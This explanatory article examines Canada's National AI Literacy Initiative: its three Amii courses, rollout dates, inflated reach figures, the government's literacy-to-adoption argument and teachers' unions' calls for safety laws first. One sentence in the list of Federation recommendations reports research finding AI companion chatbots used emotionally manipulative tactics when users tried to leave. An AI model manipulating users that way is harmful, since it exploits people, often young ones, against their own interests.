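# Canada's free national AI literacy program

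## What Canada launched in September 2026

The National AI Literacy Initiative is a Canadian federal program of free courses about artificial intelligence (AI). AI literacy means, roughly, the knowledge and judgment to recognise AI, use it, check its output and decide when not to use it. The government announced the program in Edmonton on 9 September 2026 with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), which develops and delivers the courses. There are three courses, one each for college and university students, school teachers and the general public. They are introductory and mostly short. The student course takes three hours, and the public course should take about 90 minutes.

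The program comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible for federal industrial and research policy. In its launch release, *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026), ISED promises practical knowledge for assessing AI-generated information and recognising risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, announced the program at Amii's headquarters. He told the audience that "education is the best hedge against change," according to Cole's *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative* (2026).

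The federal government had promised the program on 4 June 2026, when Prime Minister Mark Carney launched AI for All, a five-year national AI strategy built around trust, opportunity and Canadian sovereignty. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists privacy and online safety laws, a public supercomputer, help for small businesses and a target of 60% business adoption of AI by 2034, along with "entry-level AI training for all Canadians". The three courses share the strategy's name, so "AI for All" can mean either the policy document or an online course.

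Amii is one of Canada's three national AI institutes, along with the Vector Institute in Toronto and Mila in Montréal. It began as a research centre more than twenty years ago and now also runs a sizeable training business. In its launch release, Amii (2026) said it had already reached 1.3 million learners worldwide and trained more than 6,600 teachers.

The federal government is contributing $13 million. Cole reported the sum on the day of the launch, as did Friesen (2026) in *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*. The ISED release, which the Government of Canada (2026) also sent out by newswire, gives the figure only in a quotation from Eleanor Olszewski, the minister for Prairies economic development, who calls the program a "$13 million national partnership". The release does not break the money down by course or year, and Amii's release does not mention the sum. By comparison, the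 strategy sets aside $30 million for CanCode, an existing program that pays non-profit groups to teach coding and AI skills to schoolchildren and their teachers.

Amii had already built the student course under an earlier program, AI Workforce Readiness, with a $5 million grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Amii's *AI Workforce Readiness* describes a free three-hour module, teaching materials for particular subjects and a national consortium of colleges and universities to use them. The federal initiative took over the module, renamed it and opened the consortium to more members. The courses for teachers and the public extend the same approach to people outside higher education.

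### What counts as AI literacy

Amii bases its definition of AI literacy on one from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. On Amii's page about the subject, AI literacy includes attitudes as well as knowledge and skills, and its purpose is to let people make sense of AI and work with it knowledgeably, ethically and in a way that is "empowering". Amii adds that an AI-literate person knows what AI is and where it turns up in daily life, uses AI tools with an awareness of their limits, and judges their output for accuracy, bias and possible harm. Such a person also acts responsibly and can take part in decisions about AI at work and in society.

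Canadian universities also use a 2025 definition by the Digital Education Council, an international higher education network. The University of Saskatchewan has adapted it for its students. Its version mentions knowledge and skills but not attitudes. It covers understanding AI, interacting with it, assessing it critically, keeping humans at the centre and adapting as the technology changes.

ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes AI literacy in more everyday language, as the understanding that lets people recognise AI, judge its outputs and "decide for themselves where it belongs in their lives".

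On any of these definitions, someone who finishes a course and then declines to use a chatbot for medical questions may be just as literate as someone who starts using one every day. But because the UNESCO wording includes attitudes, a survey that asks people how confident they feel about AI can be mistaken for a measure of literacy when it may only measure confidence. This distinction matters because the government's argument for the program depends on how knowledge, confidence and use are related.

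### The three courses

ISED describes the program as a progression in which people "understand AI, use AI and, for those who choose, build with AI". The Essentials courses mainly cover the first two steps. Amii tells students that its course covers concepts and responsible use, not the underlying code and engineering, so anyone who wants to build AI systems will need other training.

**Essentials for Students** is the oldest and best documented of the three. It is a self-paced, three-hour online course, known until this year as Module 0. When Amii (2025) introduced the consortium's first members, it listed three sections in the course: AI literacy, responsible AI, and AI in the real world. According to the course page, Amii's *Being AI-ready starts here*, the course starts from basic definitions, explains technical ideas through analogies and assumes little or no background. It teaches students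 to write better prompts for generative AI tools and to evaluate the output, including by checking sources. Amii bases the learning outcomes on UNESCO's AI Competency Framework for Students.

Rules on using AI differ between institutions and often between instructors, so partway through the program students have to find and read the AI policies of their own institution and course. The last slide reminds them to defer to their instructor's policy. Students across the country therefore get the same explanation of how AI works, while their instructors decide whether they may use a chatbot to help with an essay.

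The three-hour student course is a general foundation, according to its course page, where faculty are asked to add case studies from their own fields. Amii's launch release could give the impression that the course itself covers many subjects, because it describes students learning to apply AI tools within a discipline, "from Nursing and Journalism to Chemistry". Amii and its member institutions are producing Curriculum Resource Packages for subject-specific teaching. The first five cover financial investment, technical communication, computational biology, early childhood education, and nursing and health care. In a June update, Amii (2026) announced five more, on accounting, academic research, journalism, logistics and cybersecurity. Instructors add this material to existing courses, so nursing students will see it only if someone in their program decides to teach it.

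Universities, colleges, polytechnics and specialty schools that join the consortium receive the course as a package they can load into their own online learning systems, and they offer it to students for free. Saint Mary's University in Halifax, which joined the earlier program, says it gave the module to faculty and staff as well as students. It is less clear whether students can take the course if their institution has not joined. Amii's launch release says entry-level students can take it "directly" through the initiative or through a participating campus. But Amii's course page promises free access only to students at member institutions, and ISED's release also describes the course as offered by participating institutions. *University students are first in line for Canada's new free AI literacy* (Sheahan, 2026) likewise describes it as a course for students at any university that joins.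 It is safer to assume that a student must attend a member institution.

**Essentials for Educators** is for teachers from kindergarten to grade 12. ISED planned to release the first of its six chapters on 21 September and the other five over the autumn. Amii's *AI Literacy for K-12 Educators* describes the course as free and open-access, so teachers do not have to wait for an employer to sign up. The course covers basic technical knowledge, ethics, safety and governance, and comes with classroom resources. Schools and school boards can also add the material to their own professional development systems. Amii's goal is to reach 50,000 educators by 2031, far above the 3,000 named in the strategy in June.

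Amii's AI Learning Kits, an older set of classroom materials for teachers, are separate from the new course. Each kit contains a teacher's handbook, sample lesson plans, slides, learning tasks, assessments, videos and discussion prompts. The seven kits cover topics ranging from the responsible use of ChatGPT to ethics and safety for elementary pupils. Amii wrote them to match Alberta's curriculum, in a $2.7 million partnership with the Alberta government, and it invites ministries elsewhere to discuss bringing its school programs to their regions. Provinces and territories run Canada's schools, so a federal program can offer training to teachers but cannot require schools to teach AI literacy.

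**Essentials for Canadians** is the course for everybody else. Amii describes it as a plain-language guide to AI in everyday life and work. It explains how AI works, where it can be useful, and how to recognise bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. In November Solomon told the technology news site BetaKit that the course would take 90 minutes and was for "every Canadian—my mom; anybody" (Cole, 2026, *Minister says Canada’s national AI literacy training will go live next month*). That is half the length of the student course.

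The plan ISED and Amii published in September was more gradual than Solomon's description suggests. Community organisations in urban, rural and remote areas would offer the first complete version and give feedback. Amii would then revise the course and put it online in English and French for anyone to take. "Launching nationally" in December does not necessarily mean that anyone in Canada can take the course at home that month.

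Workers and job seekers can also find short AI courses through the Training Finder on Job Bank, the federal employment website. A separate department, Employment and Social Development Canada, runs the Training Finder. ISED's release presents it as part of the same effort, but it is a training directory and is not part of the Essentials series.

### The timetable

The official dates differ slightly between announcements, partly because Canada announced the program on 9 September and formally launched it on 21 September.

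| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Amii names the first 29 members of its earlier student consortium |
| 4 June 2026 | Carney launches the strategy, which promises a literacy initiative |
| 9 September 2026 | Solomon and Amii announce the initiative in Edmonton |
| 10 September 2026 | Amii's date for opening applications to the consortium |
| 21 September 2026 | Formal launch; ISED's date for new institutions to join; first chapter for educators |
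| 29 September 2026 | Amii's target date for a bilingual student course |
| Autumn 2026 | Planned release of five more chapters for educators |
| 4 December 2026 | Amii's planned date for the public course, through community organisations |

Amii gave 10 September as the date for colleges and universities that wanted to join, while ISED gave 21 September. The dates could both be right if institutions could apply from 10 September, then become members and start offering the course from 21 September. In the newswire version of its release, ISED says the later date is for institutions "not yet consortium members", which supports this reading. Existing members had been using the module since December 2025.

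By mid-November, Cole was describing the student and educator courses as launched. It is less certain that the bilingual version was ready by 29 September. The main uncertainty is whether the public course has opened. In a November interview, Solomon promised it for December without naming a day. As of 5 December 2026, there appeared to be no news report that it had opened on 4 December, so that date should count as a plan until Amii or ISED confirms it.

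Some press coverage described the public course as available too early. *Canadians can sign up for the government's free AI basics course* (Mountjoy, 2026) appeared in mid-September, about three months before the course was due to open.

### Who the one million are

The figure most often attached to the program is one million, and it is easy to misread. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches free AI training program targeting 1 million Canadians* (2026) is an example: the headline suggests a million members of the public, although the article itself specifies post-secondary students. The strategy had been narrower still. It said that AI literacy content would "reach 1 million entry level post-secondary students", meaning people near the start of a college or university program. ISED's September release dropped "entry level" and added a qualifier, so that the program was now to reach "up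 to" one million post-secondary students. The teachers come on top of that number, as does everyone who takes the public course, and neither launch release sets a target for the public course at all. (Cole's September report also turned the 50,000 educators into 50,000 "institutes", which would be a very different program.)

"Reach" here means the number of students who could take a course, for instance because their university has joined the consortium. Enrolment, the number who sign up or start, is smaller, and completion is smaller still. A university with 30,000 students adds 30,000 to a program's reach on the day it joins, even if only a few hundred of them ever open the first page.

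Amii's consortium had grown large by this measure before any federal money arrived. In October 2025 it had 29 institutions, representing more than 500,000 students. Membership rose to 41 institutions in December (Amii, 2025), 57 in the June 2026 update, and 61 at the September launch, when they represented more than 900,000 students. If the federal target means students at member institutions, the program was about nine-tenths of the way to one million on the day Solomon announced it, and a handful of large universities could supply the rest. If the target means only entry-level students, as it did in the strategy, the starting point was lower, because the 900,000 presumably include students in every year of study.

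The number of students who actually take the course is much smaller. In October 2025, when its members represented half a million students, Amii expected to give the three-hour training to about 9,000 of them by May 2026, or fewer than one in fifty. It expected to train 125,000 a year in 2027 and 2028. At that rate, training a million people would take eight years, although federal support may speed things up. The early rollout seems to have gone more slowly than planned. Amii had scheduled a full release for the winter semester of 2026, but in June it described the module as ready to launch after a pilot. It said that members had run pilots "of varying scales" but did not say how many students had taken part.

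Official documents have not always kept these quantities apart. The strategy states that Amii "already trains 125,000 students annually in AI knowledge and skills", but Amii's June update, published three weeks later, still gave 125,000 a year as the consortium's goal. The strategy's figure may include pupils in Amii's school programs or learners on other courses, but it is more likely a target mistaken for a result. Amii's literacy page says the Google grant helped it "reach 858,000 post-secondary students" with foundational AI training by September 2026. That is close to the consortium's entire student population at the time. The module's planned intake up to May was only 9,000, so the 858,000 is almost certainly the number of students whose institutions had access to it.

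Neither launch release includes a target for enrolments or completions in any of the three courses. Amii could correctly report that the initiative had reached a million students without anyone outside the program knowing how many had spent three hours on the course.

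## The government's case: literacy leads to trust, and trust to use

The government's case for the initiative starts from the fact that Canadian businesses have been slow to use modern AI, even though Canadian researchers helped invent it. In the strategy, ISED cites an international survey that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy and 42nd on trust in AI, and concludes that "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints" on adoption.

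In economics, a binding constraint is the factor currently limiting a result. If a bakery has plenty of flour but only one oven, the oven is the binding constraint, and buying more flour will not produce more bread. ISED's wording, taken literally, amounts to the strong claim that cheaper software or faster computers would do little to increase AI use in Canada until people knew more about AI and trusted it more.

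ISED's remedy follows from that diagnosis. "For Canadians to benefit from AI, they must first learn to use it," the strategy argues, and to use it they need to trust it. Applied to the free courses, the full argument has five steps:

1. A course raises people's AI literacy.
2. People who understand AI better trust it more.
3. People who trust AI use it more.
4. As more people use AI, more businesses adopt it.
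5. Wider business adoption raises output and creates jobs.

ISED never lists these steps in one place and only implies some of them. It also relies on more than the courses to achieve them. Financing and advice for small businesses, for example, are meant to help with the fourth step.

### Where literacy sits in the strategy

The strategy has three aims, each with two pillars. The trust pillars are protections for Canadians and partnerships with other countries. The opportunity pillars are skills and the adoption of AI by businesses and public services. The sovereignty pillars are computing infrastructure and support for Canadian AI companies. The literacy initiative is part of the skills pillar, "Empowering Canadians", so it falls under opportunity. The Prime Minister of Canada's launch release also lists it there.

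To explain how Canada will earn the public's trust, ISED points mainly to privacy and online safety laws, a larger AI safety institute and a certification label for trustworthy products. Global News also presented the label as the government's response to the lack of trust. ISED describes literacy as essential to "safe and confident use", which is slightly different from saying that literacy leads to trust.

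The argument can be read in two ways. On one reading, literacy produces trust, and trust produces use. Linke, Amii's chief executive, seemed to have this in mind when speaking in Amii's launch release of helping Canadians navigate a digital world "with confidence and trust". On the other reading, literacy and trust are separate requirements, and people need both to use AI. The courses could then succeed without making anyone trust AI more, because laws and certification would provide the trust. But if those protections arrived late, the courses would not raise use much by themselves.

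For each stage of the progression from understanding AI to using and building it, a chart in the strategy gives a barrier, a solution and an expected result. Free literacy programs belong to the first stage, where the expected result is Canadians who can engage with AI "confidently and safely". Competitive small businesses and thriving workers are expected results of the second stage, where the solutions are job placements, mid-career retraining and college programs. ISED therefore presents an introductory course as only a first step toward business adoption.

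### What the 2025 consultation contributed

The strategy followed a 30-day public consultation in October 2025. ISED's summary, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), reports more than 11,300 participants and over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. The government also appointed 28 people from universities, companies, think tanks and non-profit groups to a task force, whose members wrote 32 reports.

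Much of what the initiative offers resembles what these people asked for. Respondents wanted AI education in schools and colleges, short credentials, public campaigns and a national literacy strategy. They put critical thinking and ethical reasoning ahead of narrow technical training. Task force members suggested professional development for teachers and national learning hubs.

The consultation is much weaker evidence that low literacy is what holds Canada back. Participants chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample. Among the 1,860 who named their sector, 35% worked in technology. Among the 3,146 who gave their age, only about 4% were under 25, although post-secondary students are the initiative's first audience. The wording of the questions also made participants likely to recommend more education, because ISED asked how Canada could "enhance AI literacy", not whether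 a lack of it was the main problem.

It is also hard to tell how many people held each view. ISED used four commercial language models to sort the responses into themes, and human reviewers checked the results. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that the summary cited little of the data or method behind its broad recommendations. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa objected to the timetable because short deadlines favour people with time and resources.

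The summary reports a general consensus that public trust depends on "transparency, accountability and robust governance", with literacy programs in a supporting role alongside certification and independent audits. One proposal does call for public education to build both trust in AI and an understanding of its limitations. Those goals may conflict, because someone who learns how often chatbots invent sources might reasonably trust them less.

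Respondents were also divided about AI itself, and many were strongly sceptical of generative AI. ISED took up their requests for education and tied them to the goal of much wider adoption, which only some respondents shared.

### How well the strategy supports each step

**From a course to literacy.** The strategy gives the number of students and teachers trained, but no test results showing what they learned. A beginner will probably learn something in three hours, but ISED does not say how much or how long they will remember it.

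The main evidence that literacy leads to trust is that Canada ranks near the bottom on both. That fits the government's explanation, but distrust could also put people off training, or something else, such as worry about jobs, could keep both low. ISED cites no study that measured people's trust before and after they learned about AI.

The strategy's own figures cast doubt on the claim that trust leads to use, at least in its simple form. Canada ranks 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI but, by a separate measure, 15th in the world for individual use, at 37%. If people had to trust AI before using it, Canada would probably rank lower on use, though the comparison is rough because the two rankings may cover different countries. ISED's answer is that "initial adoption has happened; deeper, confident integration has not". This is plausible, since a person might ask a chatbot for recipes but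 not for help with a tax return. But the strategy includes no measure of deeper use, so there is no way to check whether trust limits it.

Use may also affect trust. According to the Prime Minister's release, slow adoption "risks undermining public trust", and ISED expects large AI projects in health care to make people see AI as a useful tool instead of a threat. If trust comes mainly from good experiences, the AI agents that the strategy promises to every post-secondary student could affect trust more than the course does. Bad experiences with the agents could lower it.

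**From personal use to business adoption.** ISED does have survey evidence here, but it points to a different problem. Nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized businesses have tried generative AI, but only about one business in eight has formally built AI into its operations. Among firms that have not adopted AI, 78% told Statistics Canada they did not see how it would benefit their goods or services.

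ISED calls this "a translation problem" and says that businesses are waiting for practical applications suited to their sector. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that a lack of literacy and trust is what limits adoption. A roofing contractor can understand and trust AI and still see no use for it in roofing work. The government could reply that a better-informed owner would find uses elsewhere, such as in estimates or scheduling, and for some firms this is surely true. The 78% figure does not distinguish firms that are overlooking something useful from those that have judged correctly.

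Amii offered stronger support for training in its June response to the strategy. It cited research by the consultancy Public First, which estimated that a shortage of sector-specific AI skills cuts potential adoption by up to 52% and costs Canada $16 billion a year. But because the estimate concerns skills for particular industries, it supports the subject packages that Amii makes for instructors more than it supports a general introduction to AI.

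**From adoption to output and jobs.** The strategy gives some good examples of AI improving results. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, a system called CHARTWatch monitors patients' vital signs and warns staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital turned it on. Maya HTT, a Quebec firm, has installed more than 200 industrial AI systems and raised production-line throughput by an average of 17%. But organisations chose and installed these specialised systems, and neither example depended on the public taking a literacy course.

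### The growth and jobs projections

ISED projects that AI will add 3% to gross domestic product (GDP), "representing nearly $200 billion", and help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. Canada's economy produces a little over $3 trillion a year, so 3% of it is roughly $100 billion. The $200 billion figure is consistent with 3% only if it adds up gains over several years, which is how The Logic's *What the new AI strategy really means for Canada* (2026) interprets it.

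It is also unclear how much of that growth the strategy is supposed to cause. ISED cites forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts", which would compound to between 1.5% and 5.6% over five years. Canada might therefore see a 3% gain without the strategy, and ISED does not say whether its 3% would be in addition to the forecast growth.

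The jobs figure has a similar problem. The strategy gives it as "up to" 250,000 jobs in one place and "over" 250,000 in another. Officials told reporters that they had worked from a "high adoption scenario", according to CP24's *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (2026). It is sensible to estimate what would happen if adoption were high, but the estimate provides no evidence that courses, or anything else in the strategy, will make it high. The government's target of 60% business adoption is for 2034, three years after the jobs are due, and ISED does not give the level of adoption it assumed for 2031.

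There is also no official estimate of how many jobs AI might eliminate. CP24 pointed to a January projection by Signal49 Research, formerly the Conference Board of Canada, that 550,000 jobs would initially be lost by 2030 as businesses restructure. Officials said they neither contested nor agreed with it. Without an estimate of losses, the 250,000 figure cannot be read as a net gain in employment.

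Naglie (2026), a former policy adviser at Ontario's finance ministry, asked the government to publish the assumptions behind its headline projections and check them against independent estimates. The memo, written for the C.D. Howe Institute think tank, may also contain the best economic argument for the literacy initiative. Naglie favours spending that leaves Canada with something lasting when the money runs out. Trained people are a clear example, and they remain useful "whether or not the projected gains materialize".

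On this view, the program needs only the first step in the chain to hold, that people learn something useful. It is also cheap. If the courses produced just one fifteen-thousandth of the projected $200 billion, the extra output would match the $13 million federal contribution. However, such a small sum fits poorly with the claim that literacy is a binding constraint. It is less than 1% of the more than $2 billion in spending reported in Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026).

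### Agency as the aim

Two days after the launch, in Cole's *Q&A: Amii CEO explains why Canada’s AI literacy initiative is about agency* (2026), Linke said that Amii wanted to give students, teachers and the public "agency", meaning roughly the ability to deal with AI successfully in their own work and lives. Amii wanted to start from people's own goals rather than "charging in telling everybody what they need to do". This reason for the courses does not depend on economic projections.

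Linke had made a related argument a year earlier, when Amii (2025) launched a paid training platform. Linke said widespread AI literacy gives a society "as many informed voices as possible" as it decides what to do with the technology. People who choose not to use AI still encounter it in hiring, lending and the news, and they vote on how governments should regulate it. They therefore have a reason to take the public course, which Linke describes as more civic in focus than the student course, which leans more towards preparing people for work.

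The government uses the same language. In its launch release, ISED promises Canadians the confidence to use AI "where it serves them" and the judgment to question it "where it does not". About as many Canadians think AI harms society as think it helps, and this approach is probably also the better way to attract sceptics, who have little reason to sign up for a course that promotes AI.

Agency is weak as a goal because nobody has said how to recognise it. When Cole asked for the benchmark for an AI-literate Canadian, Linke replied, "I'm not sure I have a specific metric." That was candid, and it need not be damning so early in a new program. But without some measure, Amii could count almost any result as a success, attributing greater use of AI among graduates to confidence they had gained and lower use to better judgment.

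Amii could measure agency by giving people realistic tasks before and after the course and seeing whether they got better at choosing when to rely on a chatbot, when to check its answer and when not to use it. A good result would be more use on tasks that AI handles well and less on tasks that it handles badly, so total use might go up or down.

### When agency and adoption conflict

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm takes the public course. She learns that chatbots can produce convincing but false figures and that some services keep the data people enter. She decides not to use AI for her clients' accounts, and the owner agrees. The course has worked by the agency standard, because she understood the risks and made a considered choice, but it has achieved nothing by the adoption standard, because the firm still counts as not using AI.

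A colleague at another firm might finish the course more enthusiastic about AI than informed about it, and start pasting confidential records into a free chatbot. If the firm tells Statistics Canada that it uses AI, it counts toward the 60% target. By the agency standard, the result is a failure, and arguably worse than if the colleague had never taken the course.

The government can reasonably reply that it does not need every graduate to use AI. If informed people use AI more on average, the courses can respect individual choice and still raise adoption overall. The target is also for businesses, not people, and meeting it would leave 40% of businesses without AI. A firm can adopt AI for inventory while its bookkeeper chooses not to use it for the accounts. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Canada’s Strategy for AI Adoption Should Start by Taking Students Seriously*, an essay by a student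 group, goes further and argues that adoption will be stronger and last longer if students have real agency.

But this reply depends on the second and third steps, where the strategy's evidence is thin. If learning about AI makes people warier on average, the aims of adoption and agency conflict, and the government would have to decide which one the courses are for. A course meant to raise adoption would spend its limited time on prompts and success stories, while one meant to build agency would spend more of it on cases where the right decision is to do without AI. Amii's published outlines include both kinds of material, but there will be some pressure to favour adoption because it has a firm number and agency has no agreed measure.

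Beyond personal choice, the student essay calls for influence over how Canada develops and deploys AI, and it objects to treating students "simply as a means to scale AI adoption". The strategy similarly promises that workers will help shape how their workplaces adopt AI. A course can prepare people to take part in these decisions, but it cannot give them a say. An employee whose manager requires an AI tool may finish the course with good reasons for not using it and still have to use it.

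## The case for protections before promotion

Critics of the strategy mostly agree with the government that Canadians distrust AI, but they think people have good reason to be wary because companies have pushed AI into schools and daily life before anyone made it safe. They argue that a course on how chatbots work would therefore address the wrong problem, and that the government should put protective laws in place before it encourages people to use AI more.

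The most forceful advocate of this argument has been the Canadian Teachers' Federation, an alliance of provincial and territorial teachers' organisations that represents more than 370,000 teachers and education workers. In a response published four days after the strategy came out, its president, Clint Johnston, said that trust would not come "while risky AI tools are flowing freely into public schools" (Canadian Teachers' Federation, 2026). Johnston wanted the government to hold technology companies accountable for making their systems safe before they reach a classroom.

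Writing in the magazine Policy Options, Mia Travers-Hayward, a policy analyst at the Federation, disputes the reasoning behind the whole strategy, that literacy leads to trust and trust to adoption. Travers-Hayward argues that Canadians distrust AI because they are "overexposed to harms and excluded from alleged benefits".

This argument makes a lot of sense. Most people trust restaurant kitchens without knowing any microbiology, because inspectors can close a dirty one. Without inspectors, a free course on bacteria might leave diners better informed and less willing to eat out.

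*Protecting Students, Educators, and Public Education in the AI Age*, a Canadian Teachers' Federation policy brief that still calls the strategy "forthcoming", includes a good example. In December 2024 hackers attacked PowerSchool, an American company whose software many Canadian school boards use, and took information about some 4 million students, parents and teachers across twenty boards, including medical details and social insurance numbers. No course would have protected those people, who had little say over the software and no way to check its security. The breach was a failure of ordinary data security, not AI, but AI tools in schools collect the same kind of information and often more of it.

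The Federation has not shown that missing safeguards are the main cause of distrust, nor has ISED shown that missing knowledge is. Participants in the government's own consultation put governance ahead of literacy as a basis for trust, which is closer to the Federation's view, but they were not a representative sample.

### What the Federation wants

The Canadian Teachers' Federation was calling for regulation well before the initiative existed. In *Towards a Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Public Education* (2023), it asked governments to classify AI for education as high-risk. The European Union's AI Act already treats key uses of AI in education this way because they can affect the course of a person's life. Companies must show that such systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them.

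The Federation has since added many recommendations. These bear most directly on the initiative:

- Companies should have to build safety into AI products that children use. The brief cites Harvard research in which AI companions, chatbots that act as friends, used emotionally manipulative tactics in 37% of users' goodbyes. A teenager who has learned about such tactics may still find it hard to leave, so the Federation wants the law to prohibit them.
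- Schools should get independent assessments of an AI tool's risks before they use it. The Federation wants companies to repeat the assessments as the technology changes, under a federal framework, because most school districts cannot do the work themselves.
- Schools should buy AI under standards as strict as those the federal government applies to its own systems. In 2019 the non-profit group Common Sense Media found that only 20% of the 150 educational products it examined met basic privacy standards.
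- Teachers and their unions should help design AI literacy courses, and the government should publish evaluations of the results.

The brief also recommends that Ottawa "invest in national AI literacy as a distinct federal priority", with training for teachers and a critical curriculum for all students. So the Federation wants education to go ahead while Parliament legislates, but it objects to education meant to get more AI into schools. In June it warned that literacy "cannot simply be a pathway to deeper AI adoption".

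The federal government can only partly meet some of these demands, because the provinces run the schools. It could publish a purchasing standard so that each district doesn't have to write its own, but the provinces wouldn't have to follow it.

The Federation's brief notes that Taylor Owen of McGill University, Helen Hayes in work for Mila, and a child health policy group at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children have all called for an independent body to oversee the risks of advanced technologies. School administrators have made a similar case from experience. *Canada's schools need a voice in the country's AI strategy* (2026), from Surrey Schools in British Columbia, compares AI with social media, which became part of young people's lives long before there were safeguards.

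The American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, moved in the same direction within a year. In the summer of 2025, it wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies developing AI for schools. By May 2026, its president was calling for restrictions on AI tools aimed at students (Sparks, 2026). The union still wanted more teacher training on safety and privacy, which suggests that even people who favour strict limits see a use for courses.

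### From 3,000 teachers to 50,000

In June the Federation complained that the literacy program was too small. The strategy called for training 3,000 teachers, fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 420,000 educators in Canada's public schools. Global News reported that even this would double existing teacher training.

By September the target had risen to more than 50,000 teachers, Friesen reported. That is roughly 12% of the workforce, which addresses much of the June complaint. But the two targets may not be comparable, because the strategy's was to train teachers and Amii's is to "reach" them by 2031, which might include a teacher who opens one chapter of an online course. Amii's target is also more than seven times the 6,600 teachers it had trained by September.

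The larger target did not satisfy the Canadian Teachers' Federation (2026). Its statement of 14 October welcomed federal investment in teachers but criticised almost everything else about the educators' course. Under the heading "Prioritize impact over scale", the Federation asked which teachers Amii would reach, what feedback they had given and how anyone would measure the effect.

A critic can consistently complain in June that a program is too small and in October that it cares too much about size, though doing so is a little awkward. A course that encourages poor uses of AI would do more damage if it reached 50,000 teachers than if it reached 3,000, so the content matters more as the program grows.

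### Teaching about AI and teaching with AI

The Federation's most serious charge in October was that the initiative asks teachers to bring AI into classrooms "before anyone, government included, can say whether these tools are safe". Whether that is fair depends on the difference between teaching about AI and teaching with it, which both the government and its critics tend to blur. Teaching about AI means explaining what it is, how it goes wrong and what it does with people's data, while teaching with AI means using it to do schoolwork or run a class. Pupils can learn about AI without using a chatbot. For example, a teacher can show a class a printed chatbot answer and ask them to find its three invented sources.

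ISED promises mostly the first kind, including lessons on bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. When the strategy came out, Elizabeth Dhuey, an economist at the University of Toronto, told Global News that it was "not about bringing AI bots" into schools, "at least I hope not". Dhuey expected children to learn about safety and why AI can be biased.

The educators' course does not entirely fit that description. According to the Federation, teachers consider in the first chapter whether AI tools have a place in their classroom at all and where to set boundaries, so they could decide against using them. But the descriptions of later chapters include "practical classroom workflow integration" and "ethical AI adoption grounded in global standards", which are phrases about teaching with AI. The Federation has the stronger argument on this point.

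Teachers also should not have to judge the safety of complicated systems by themselves. A grade 4 teacher can notice that a reading app gives silly answers, but cannot find out where the company stores recordings of the children's voices or whether it uses them to train a model. The government can fairly respond that teachers need to make some judgments even with good laws. A regulator might approve an app for general use, but a teacher would still have to decide whether it suits a particular lesson on fractions.

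The Federation overreaches in one place. Amii's first chapter says that AI can make some work easier, but that "sometimes" the practice and sustained thinking in a task are important parts of learning. "Not sometimes. Always," the Federation replied. "Usually" would have been a fair correction, but "always" is hard to defend as a rule for every task. A student with dyslexia who has software read a history text aloud skips some effort, but not the effort the history lesson was meant to require.

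Phil McRae of the Alberta Teachers' Association said in Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* that teachers accept narrow uses of AI but worry deeply about systems that imitate people.

The best argument against waiting is that children already use AI. Indra Kubicek, who runs Digital Moment, a Montréal non-profit that trains teachers, says in Be Giant's *The case for urgently training 400,000 Canadian teachers on AI* that they do so before they know what it is. If pupils already do their homework with chatbots, a school that provides no AI tools still has to deal with the problems this causes. Travers-Hayward accepts part of this argument, conceding that regulating AI products for schools "cannot prevent children from using chatbots to do their homework".

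Even trained teachers are limited by their schools' budgets, however. The Federation warns in its brief that poorly funded schools will fall back on free versions of AI tools, which are less accurate than paid ones. A teacher there may understand the problem but have no money to fix it.

### Where the new laws stand

The strategy promised new laws, and the government introduced two important bills within two weeks of publishing it. Neither was in force by 5 December 2026.

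Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, came first. The government introduced it on 10 June. Most attention has gone to its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, the subject of CP24's *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026), but the bill also covers major AI chatbots. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) explains that companies would have a legal duty of care and would need to implement a child-friendly safety plan. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would review the plans.

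The House of Commons heritage committee approved at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). By 5 December it had one day of public testimony left and was due to start on amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so some version of the bill will probably pass.

C-34 would meet part of the demand for safety by design. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the committee on 1 December that the duty to design services with children's protection in mind was one of the bill's strengths. But hardly anyone can yet say what the duty would require. Geist's *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to a commission that does not exist. These decisions include which features platforms must build to protect children.

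C-34 may also leave a gap where schools most need protection. Travers-Hayward points out that some AI tutors might not meet the bill's definition of a chatbot. The bill would let the government close the gap by declaring them a regulated service, which the Federation's analyst wants it to do.

Not every protective law will make people more trusting. *Mark Carney's Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users* (LeBrun, 2026) reports warnings from advocacy groups that the age checks could seriously harm vulnerable communities. To keep children off social media, platforms would have to check adults' ages too, and some adults would need to provide identity documents or submit to a face scan. This may not reassure people who already distrust technology companies.

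The privacy bill, C-36, is further behind. Solomon introduced it on 15 June to replace a 25-year-old private-sector privacy law. According to CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026), the bill would set higher standards for how organisations handle children's data. This is close to one of the Federation's requests. Companies could face fines of up to $25 million or 5% of their global revenue.

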